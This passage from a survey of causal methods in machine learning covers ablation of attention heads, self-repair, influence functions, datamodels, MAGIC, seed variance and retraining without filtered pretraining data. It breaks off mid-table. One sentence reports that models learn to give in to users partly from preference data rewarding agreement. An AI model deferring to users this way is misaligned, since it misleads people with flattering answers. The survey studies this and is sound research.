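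Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt listed four random words and repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log probability of the correct word. The correlation between the faulty and correct results was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap, but a researcher who saw only the faulty ranking would have had no sign of the mistake.

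Measuring accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. An ablation can't lower a score of zero, however much damage it does. When accuracy is near 100%, removing a head may make the model much less confident without changing its first choice, so accuracy stays the same. The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems because it can always go lower.

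With the corrected program and the better measure, Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half, to guard against choosing heads that had only done well by luck. Switching off one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting the typical probability of the right word from about 44% to 29%. The average effect was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of these sets matched the original five, so luck is a very unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.001).

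These controls show that the five heads matter more for copying than ordinary heads do, but not that they are specialised for it. Four of the five were in the first two layers, on which all later processing depends. To test for specialisation, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying, much as Avicenna tried a drug on opposite illnesses. The difference was only 0.139, so about two thirds of the effect on copying also appeared on arithmetic. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time. In a larger repeat with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it 27.4% of the time.

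The claim of specialisation therefore failed for GPT-2 small. It held (*p* = 0.001) in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, where the faulty and correct programs again gave unrelated results. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage in both models may come from the unnatural zeros.

### Causes that a single ablation misses

Even a correct ablation can miss a component that helps produce the behaviour, because the behaviour may be overdetermined, like the fire in Mackie's barn. Mueller argues that overdetermination is rare in everyday life but should be common in neural networks, where thousands of neurons act at once and many do similar things.

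The overlap need not be complete. Suppose that either of two neurons alone raises a third to 95% of its maximum activity, and together they raise it to 100%. Removing either one lowers the third neuron's activity by 5 percentage points, while removing both may lower it by all 100. A researcher who keeps only components with an individual effect of at least 10 points will discard both neurons, even though the third may depend entirely on them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that removing a neuron from the brain would be very informative if it were a single "grandmother cell" that represented one's grandmother, but would reveal much less if the representation were spread over many neurons.

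Roll and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in larger models. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, then checked the model's answers for symptoms from a test for aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In models with about 1 billion parameters, at least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after damage to a feed-forward block and 56.8% after damage to attention. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When they zeroed a quarter of the weights in one of the feed-forward matrices across several layers at once, the model got stuck repeating itself in 41% of its answers. The same damage to one of the attention matrices had almost no effect.

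In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety broke the network's state into a large set of features and found fifteen that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits, against an average preference of 3.73. But with all fifteen removed, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the network's state, so other features could have supplied the name.

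None of this proves strict overdetermination, in which removing one cause changes nothing. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that most components probably make a small but measurable contribution. Small contributions could also explain the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, if each layer's was too small for its removal to cause a symptom.

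If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one does not prevent it. Removing components in combination would reveal this, but GPT-2 small already has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller therefore recommends also activating a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. Activating either of the two neurons should then produce the behaviour.

The other problem Mueller describes is that dependence does not always carry over from one link of a causal chain to the next. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a head in a network may strengthen both a neuron that favours an answer and another that opposes it. Removing the head can then leave the answer unchanged, even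 though the first neuron depends on the head and the answer depends on that neuron.

Researchers who keep only components that affect the final output will therefore leave gaps in their explanations. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the feature instead of on the model's answer, and found a chain in which the first layers detect particular numbers, later layers detect lists of numbers, and even later layers detect increasing lists.

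Mueller still prefers this counterfactual approach to regularity theories, which reduce causes to correlations, and cites Mill as a source of them. The criticism is fair for Mill's method of agreement, but his method of difference also compares cases with and without the suspected cause.

### How a network makes up for a loss

Mueller also describes a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and unlike overdetermination, it has well-known parallels in language models. When researchers remove certain attention heads from GPT-2 small, "backup" heads that had contributed little begin to do a similar job. This is one form of self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives because other components make up for the loss.

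Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common it is. A head can raise the score of the correct next token directly, through what it adds to the final state, or indirectly, by influencing later components. Suppose that a head's direct contribution is 0.5 logits. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3:

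self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

In "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed each attention head in turn from the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, using resample ablation on a million tokens of its training text. They ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the network made up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair, but rarely for all of it. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and the correct token scored higher without the head than with it.

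Some of the repair came only from rescaling. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final state by a measure of the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger than before. If the correct token had a score of 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, removing the head would leave 9.5. If the division then makes everything that remains 2% larger, the score becomes 9.69. The net loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded.

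Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. Its size depends on how one removes the head. On the tokens where one head mattered most, the rescaling worked in this direction 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They traced another part of the repair to a few neurons that normally cancel some of the output of earlier components, and cancel less when those components are missing. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

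### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which ordinary ablations conceal. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of a component, intact and removed, so it cannot show whether another component switches on when the first one fails or has been responding to it in proportion all along. Telling these apart requires Mill's method of concomitant variation, which here means varying the first component by degrees and measuring how the other responds.

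They asked four models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers forced these core neurons to take various values and expressed each value as a dose:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − forced value) / (activity on the partner statement − activity on this statement)

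The midpoint is the average of the neuron's activity on a true statement and its false partner. If the activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4.

| Forced value | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite verdict. Zero ablation, in the last row, makes this neuron signal "false" more strongly than it does for the false statement itself, whichever statement the model is reading, so it does not silence the neuron. If the two activities were 4.5 and 3.5, the midpoint would still be 4, but zero ablation would give the true statement a dose of −8. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for each pair, and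 the dose in resample ablation depends on which input supplies the replacement. In all three methods, the dose varies from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter does not choose it.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced a component's activity with its activity on the partner statement, where the core neurons had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the model's margin in favour of the right verdict fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, this contribution, *E*, roughly followed a straight line:

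*E* = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ (gamma) is a fixed slope. The researchers call the component a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative. For example, a counterweight with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where the dose is +1, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1.

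On the straight-line account, the component was already opposing the core neurons, and its contribution rises because their signal has gone. If the component switched on only to repair damage, its contribution would stay level until the signal was weak enough, and then rise. A researcher who saw only the first and last figures might think that this had happened.

The researchers fitted each line to three doses, +1, 0 and −1, and then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines' predictions were typically off by 9% of the range over which the component's contribution varied, and they explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. These 68 are the components that respond to the core, which is not quite the same as those that fit a line,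 since a component with zero slope would also fit one. The size of the slope could be partly predicted from the network's weights alone, which supports the view that the opposition exists before any ablation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on completing sentences with names followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. If an ordinary ablation gives each prompt a different dose, a component with a fixed slope will respond by a different amount on each prompt. The two studies also report different figures for rescaling, which explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the newer one. Both figures may be right for their own kind of intervention, because removing a head usually makes the network's state smaller, while swapping a neuron's value for its partner's need not.

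The law is the best available account of self-repair in the true-or-false task, but it is only a promising hypothesis elsewhere because the evidence does not yet cover self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task, at the single token where the model gives its verdict. They chose components that were visibly connected with words for truth and falsity, so the large share of counterweights may not be typical. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and is no longer linear, which illustrates Mill's warning about extending a numerical relation too far. Because the doses of ½ lie between those used for fitting, the test shows that the response is smooth but may not distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. Rushing and Nanda made their measurements on ordinary text, which has no true and false counterparts from which to calculate a dose.

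### From the network back to its training

A network ablation that passes all these checks shows that a component contributes to a behaviour now, but the result would be the same whatever training had produced the component. Aamir and Bin Adil cite earlier evidence that models learn to give in to users partly from preference data that rewards agreement. Their experiment can't test this, because removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have the same effect if the model had learned to give in from arguments in its pretraining text.

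Repeating an ablation on versions of a model from before and after a training stage brings researchers somewhat closer to tracing behaviour to that stage. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the base versions of their four models, which suggests that pretraining created them before the models learned to follow instructions. Roll and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had 81% fewer symptoms after damage than their base versions, but in similar proportions. Instruction tuning apparently made the models more robust without much changing which kind of damage caused which symptom. In both studies, the evidence about training comes from comparing two versions of a model, with ablation used only to measure them.

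Researchers can also undo the changes fine-tuning made, one layer at a time, so that what they remove is a product of training. But this doesn't show which fine-tuning examples were responsible. To find that out, they have to change the examples and retrain the model, or estimate the result of doing so.

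## Estimating the effect of single training examples, 2017 to 2026

The smallest retraining ablation leaves out one training example, such as a document or an image. The leave-one-out effect is the behaviour of a model trained with the example minus the behaviour of a model trained without it, which applies Mill's method of difference to that example.

"Behaviour" can be any number measured on the finished model, such as its loss on one test question. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) says that measuring a single training example's effect on such a number by retraining is typically infeasible. Since 2017, researchers have looked for ways to estimate these effects with less retraining and have checked the estimates by retraining on a smaller scale.

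### The influence function

Influence functions come from a branch of statistics concerned with how much a few unusual observations can distort a result. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. They wanted to know what would happen to a model's prediction if one example were left out of the training set, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Their method needs only the finished model and its data.

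Suppose training on *n* examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss *L*(θ), where ℓₖ is the loss on example *k*. The gradient ∇*L* (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero at θ*. If the weight of example *k* is reduced by a small amount ε, training minimises *L* − εℓₖ instead. Setting ε to 1/*n* removes the example completely.

1. At the new minimum the two gradients balance, so ∇*L* = ε∇ℓₖ.
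2. Close to the old minimum, ∇*L* is roughly *H*Δ. Here Δ is the distance the parameters have moved, and *H*, the Hessian, is a table showing how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves.
3. Therefore *H*Δ ≈ ε∇ℓₖ, which gives Δ ≈ ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓₖ.
4. A behaviour *m* changes by about ∇*m* · Δ. With ε = 1/*n*, this gives the influence estimate:

behaviour without example *k* − behaviour with it ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*m* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓₖ

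The leave-one-out effect is the same quantity with the opposite sign. An example has a large influence if parameter changes that make the model worse at that example also change the behaviour. The inverse Hessian reduces the influence in directions where moving the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Let the training data be the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the loss on each be half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the average, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The average of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. In this model, the estimate from *n* numbers is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with 100 numbers it would be 1% too small.

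The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- The loss has a single lowest point, and training reaches it.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction there, so that *H* has an inverse.
- Removing a whole example has about the effect that a tiny reduction in its weight would suggest.
- The same data always produce the same model.

Large networks violate most of these conditions. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), they have many equally good solutions, and training usually stops at parameters that are not a minimum, where the formula may be undefined. The Hessian for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

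### From single removals to random subsets

Other researchers kept retraining but gave up removing one example at a time. In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou proposed data Shapley, which gives each example its Shapley share of a model's performance. In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups both with methods that train models on random subsets of the data. A datamodel takes three steps:

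1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for instance, half the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the behaviour of interest.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from the examples present, with one score for each example:

predicted behaviour = constant + sum of the scores of the examples present

Training models on random halves of the data extends Fisher's argument for factorial experiments to thousands of factors. With 50,000 examples, 10,000 leave-one-out runs would test fewer than 10,000 examples, once each. With 10,000 random halves, every example is present in about 5,000 runs and absent from about 5,000, and its score is close to the difference between the average results of the two groups. The other examples in each half are chosen at random, so their effects are not systematically confused with the effect of the one under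 study. They still add noise, which is why the method needs so many models.

Datamodels can also detect causes that single removals miss. Suppose that either of two near-identical documents is enough to raise a quirk from 2% to 20% of answers. Removing one from the full dataset changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. In random halves of the dataset, the other document is missing about half the time, and each document then adds 18 percentage points, so each gets a score of about 9 points. But the score measures an example's average effect in a dataset half the size, which may differ from its effect in the full one.

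TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs far fewer models. It uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a few thousand numbers, then treats the network as a linear model with those numbers as inputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) used 2,048 numbers for each text instead of the 124 million in a full GPT-2 small gradient.

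### What influence functions estimate in a deep network

To get around the missing inverse, researchers usually replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and add a small constant λ (lambda), called damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the result means. It does not approximate the effect of retraining without the example. It approximates the solution to another problem, which starts from the finished network and looks for new parameters that minimise

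change in outputs on the training data + (λ/2) × (distance from the old parameters)² − (1/*n*) × loss on example *k*

The minus sign favours parameters that do worse on example *k*, while the other two terms keep the network close to what it was. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence they use to measure the change in outputs. The calculation is closer to making a finished network forget an example than to training one without it. If an early example changed the rest of training, the leave-one-out effect would include the consequences, but this estimate could miss them.

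Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, interpret influence functions more favourably. They treat each training run as a random draw and prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect one would find by following an example's influence through a long training run. Their proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum.

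Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took the proximal Bregman response as the quantity to estimate. They approximated the Gauss–Newton matrix with EK-FAC, a method that breaks the matrix into small blocks, and computed influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Nobody could check those scores by retraining models of that size.

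Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used smaller models to test methods that rank training examples by their effect. They filtered out of the training text every sentence they could find with some property, such as a reflexive ("The boy hurt himself") or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, then used test cases that only the first model got right. The filtered sentences were therefore responsible for the correct answers, and a good method should rank them highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the proportion that did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method.

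A training example without the property may still be a cause. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to look for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical construction without containing it. The researchers removed these sentences and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, then repeated the process with a matched random group. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random group did, for all 15 constructions in each of five models. For test loss, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in the same direction in all five models is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. These results show that influence functions choose better than chance, but not that their scores predict how much a removal will matter.

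### Scores against real retraining

The standard test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random part of the training data, and record its behaviour. They predict the result of each run by adding up the scores of the examples that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, so 1 means the predicted order is exactly right and 0 means it is no better than chance.

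*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) improved on earlier results by calculating influence without a Hessian. The method works backwards through every step of a training run and adds up how a tiny change in each example's weight would have altered the final behaviour. For an image classifier with a random 1% of its training data removed, it scored 0.96, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

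MAGIC's scores predict how changing the training data would have affected one particular model, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial parameters and the data order, whereas a datamodel predicts the average effect across models trained on the same recipe. Computing the scores for each behaviour takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and training has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. A few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand usually make it smooth enough, but then the method can't account for the data in those steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring mixtures of many behaviours in each backward pass and reconstructing approximate scores for each behaviour.

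Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on language models only in fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on small models trained from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic in four formats. The models learned to multiply and then add, and were tested on adding and then multiplying. Over a whole run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% a step, which would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰. The usual 32-bit numbers stop at about 10³⁸, and nearly half of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, on too few retrainings to distinguish from chance.

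MAGIC did much better over stretches of 100 steps, starting from saved versions of the larger model.

| Source | Method | Model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary and colleagues | EK-FAC | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | 0.46 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | MAGIC | Image classifier | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | MAGIC, whole run | 86 million parameters, from scratch | 0.17–0.22 |
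| Lee and colleagues | MAGIC, 100 steps | 152 million parameters, from scratch | 0.86–0.99 |

The rows are not directly comparable. The EK-FAC score is for removing half the data and predicting the average over several seeds, which is harder in some ways than removing 1% and predicting a single run. In the smaller model, a 400-step window scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so the low score may be due to the window's length, the batch size or both. Still, the evidence so far supports MAGIC for fine-tuning and short stretches of pretraining, but not for a whole pretraining run.

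Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and training algorithms. The correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09, so a block that helped in one run was about as likely as any other to help in the next. The kinds of text that mattered were more stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A company deciding what to leave out of its next model's training data, as OpenAI was with the goblins, would therefore learn little from a list of the individual texts that mattered in the last one.

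### How much models differ by chance

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on seed variance in pretraining. It covers 50 runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and runs of the same size differ only in the seed. Overall accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the models often got different questions right. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with four equally common answers, a score of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time, against 25% by chance.

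Two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in the loss during training and worse final scores. A random pair of the ten runs would include at least one of the faulty runs 38% of the time.

For larger models, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters. The standard deviation between runs was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion, 0.49 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 0.52 on the mathematics test GSM8k, and 1.75 on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. These figures may be too low for runs that also vary the data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that initial parameters and data order contributed comparable amounts of variation in fine-tuning.

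Take 0.5 points as a typical standard deviation, and suppose that removing some data lowers a score by 0.1 points. With *r* runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

√(0.5²/*r* + 0.5²/*r*) = 0.71/√*r*

An effect of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero if the standard error is 0.05, which takes 200 runs in each arm. If each run cost $14,000, as Olmo 3's post-training did, the 400 runs would cost $5.6 million.

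Even with 200 runs, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a paired difference, (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/δ², where δ is the true effect and *V* is the variance of a single difference. For independent runs, *V* is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5.

| True effect, in points | Runs per arm for two standard errors | Runs per arm for an 80% chance of detection |
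|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 392 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 39,200 |

Removing one document among millions would usually change a benchmark score by far less than 0.01 points. Measuring leave-one-out effects by brute force is therefore hopeless for most pretraining data, even with a few hundred training runs.

Researchers can reduce this number by giving both runs in a pair the same seed. If the scores within a pair had a correlation of 0.9, *V* would fall to 0.05, and 40 pairs would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1. In a study of small image classifiers, *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), paired comparisons detected a difference only a third as large as the standard deviation between runs.

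A factorial design also makes small effects easier to measure. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0036 in the loss between repeated runs of small language models. Training 16 configurations with two seeds each gave a standard error of about 0.0013 for each average effect. Averaging over several tests can also reduce noise. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the average of ten test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over three runs, but this probably understates the variation because the runs shared the first 90% of their training.

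Developers sometimes report a margin of error that covers only the choice of test questions, and that margin can be much too small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project where it was 3.4 points either way, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

Seed variance also limits how well any attribution method can score. Vary and colleagues trained models on random halves of a dataset, several times for each half, and separated the variation due to the data from the variation due to chance. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times that due to the data. For two language models fine-tuned from a fixed starting point, it was only 0.19 and 0.39 times as large. If λ now stands for this ratio and researchers average *R* retrainings for each subset, the highest possible correlation is

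1/√(1 + λ/*R*)

For the image classifier, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one retraining and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 with five retrainings, a perfect method would score 0.96, so noise does not explain why EK-FAC scored 0.46.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that random variation often drowned out the influence of a single example. They advised trusting estimates only for pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence, which were rare. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that the average may hide an effect. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but removing its neighbour made predictions vary much more from run to run while shifting the average only modestly. Comparing only averages would have understated the neighbour's effect,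 which matters to a developer who needs consistent models.

### Why single effects do not add up

Researchers usually want to know about groups of examples, such as all the texts from one website. Adding up the individual scores can give the wrong answer for a group, even when every individual effect is exact. In the model that averages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, removing the 4 changes nothing, because it equals the average, and removing the 10 lowers the average by 1.5. The two effects sum to −1.5, but removing both numbers lowers the average by 2, from 4 to 2. This is because removing the 10 brings the average down to 2.5, so removing the 4 as well lowers it by another 0.5.

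Redundancy can make the error much larger. If a hundred documents state the same fact, their leave-one-out effects may add up to zero, even though removing all hundred leaves the model unable to state the fact. When documents have an effect only in combination, the sum is too large instead.

No choice of scores can solve this problem in general. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, where a behaviour appears only if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For instance, groups 1 and 2 might each teach a model to calculate, and groups 3 and 4 might each teach it to present the answer.

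| Groups in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 |

If the behaviour were a sum of four scores, those scores would have to total 2 according to the top two rows and 0 according to the bottom two. Adding a constant does not remove the contradiction, because it changes both totals by the same amount. The paper recommends nonlinear datamodels, which predict the result for a whole subset directly and can represent such combinations. Researchers still have to train on enough of the combinations to fit these datamodels.

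A high LDS is little evidence that a method can handle redundant documents, because the test removes data at random. If a fact appears in two documents, removing a random 1% of the data takes out both only about once in 10,000 trials. If it appears in five, all of them are removed about once in ten billion trials. MAGIC's score of 0.97 therefore shows that it can predict the effects of scattered deletions, but is little evidence that it can predict the effect of deleting everything on one subject. Its accuracy also falls as the removals grow from 1% to 20% of the data, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

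Lee and colleagues' experiment shows how much individual and group results can differ. The worked examples had scores close to zero on average, because the helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out. The researchers then continued training from the point where the skill was first appearing, for eight passes over the data, and left out one eighth of the blocks. The model solved 148 of the 200 test problems on average when they left out random blocks, but none when they left out all the worked examples. The scores covered only 100 steps and the deletion lasted much longer, so this is not a direct failure of MAGIC's predictions. The worked examples were also in the same format as the test, so the model may have lacked the format more than the arithmetic. Still, anyone who added up the scores would have expected the worked examples to make almost no difference, and only removing the whole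 group revealed that the model could not learn the task without them.

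## Retraining without part of the pretraining data, 2023 to 2026

Removing a whole category of text can reveal an effect that does not show up in the scores of single documents, as happened with the worked examples in the arithmetic experiment. Researchers have run similar tests on much more web text, removing toxic posts, hazardous science or discussion of AI. These tests are about as close as anyone can get to Mill's method of difference for pretraining data, but a filter always changes something besides the category it is meant to remove.

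### How to leave out a category

The basic design has five steps:

1. Choose a category of text and a behaviour that it might affect.
2. Build a filter, which may be a list of words or a small model trained to recognise the category, and delete the documents it flags.
3. Fill the gap, so that the new training run is as long as the old one.
4. Train a model from scratch on the new data and keep everything else the same.
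5. Give both models the same tests.

The choice made in the third step affects what the experiment measures.

| Way of filling the gap | What changes besides the category |
|---|---|
| Leave it empty | The model gets less training. |
| Repeat some of the remaining text | The model reads less distinct text, and some of it twice. |
| Add new text from the same source | Every other subject takes up a slightly larger share. |
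| Add harmless text on related subjects | The model reads more about those subjects than before. |

Training compute depends mainly on model size and the number of training tokens. If both stay the same, the comparison is compute-matched, and a difference in behaviour can't come from a shorter run. It could still come from repetition or a loss of variety. Researchers can check for this with the kind of control Chen and colleagues used, a third model trained after removing an equal amount of random text and filling the gap in the same way.

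Suppose the full model answers 60% of some questions correctly, the filtered model 52%, and the model with random deletions 58%. Of the filtered model's 8-point drop, 2 points come from losing text of any kind, which leaves 6 for the category. Those 6 points may not all be due to toxicity, because toxic forum posts also differ from average web text in style and subject. A stricter control would delete polite posts from the same forums.

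### Toxic text, poor text and whole sources

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some, they used a classifier to remove toxic or low-quality documents from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and compared their scores with those of a model trained on all of C4.

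| Removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, loose threshold | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxic text, stricter threshold | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxic text, strictest threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
| Lowest-quality text | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |

In the first three rows, scores fall as the filter removes more toxic text, which resembles concomitant variation. The total amount of text also falls, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the lower scores. All their models trained for the same number of steps, so the filters reduced the amount of distinct text but not the length of training.

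The filters in the last two rows both kept 73% of the text, yet the scores differ by 4.3 points, so it matters which text a filter removes. One of these models improved after losing a quarter of its data. That makes a simple shortage of text a less likely explanation for the toxicity results, but still a possible one, because the benefit of dropping poor text may have outweighed the harm of having less. A model trained without a random quarter of C4 would have helped to settle the question.

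Longpre and colleagues also trained nine models on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, leaving out a different group of sources each time. Removing the academic group, 13% of the text, raised the score on academic questions by 2.2%. Removing Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web that made up 27%, lowered that score by 5.9%. Academic papers may still teach a model about academic subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books cover many of the same topics, so much of the information remains without the papers.

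Medical research seems to be harder to replace. Removing PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, lowered the score on biomedical questions by 5.8%, while removing Common Crawl, which is almost twice as large, lowered it by 4.6%. Longpre and colleagues could afford to run each experiment only once, so the smaller differences, including the gain of 2.2%, may be noise.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

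Overlap between sources is a practical problem for developers who want a model to be ignorant of something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone deliberately cause a disease outbreak. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a midtraining stage rich in scientific text.

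The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The filtered models were trained for slightly more than one pass over their data to match the unfiltered model's token count.

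| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
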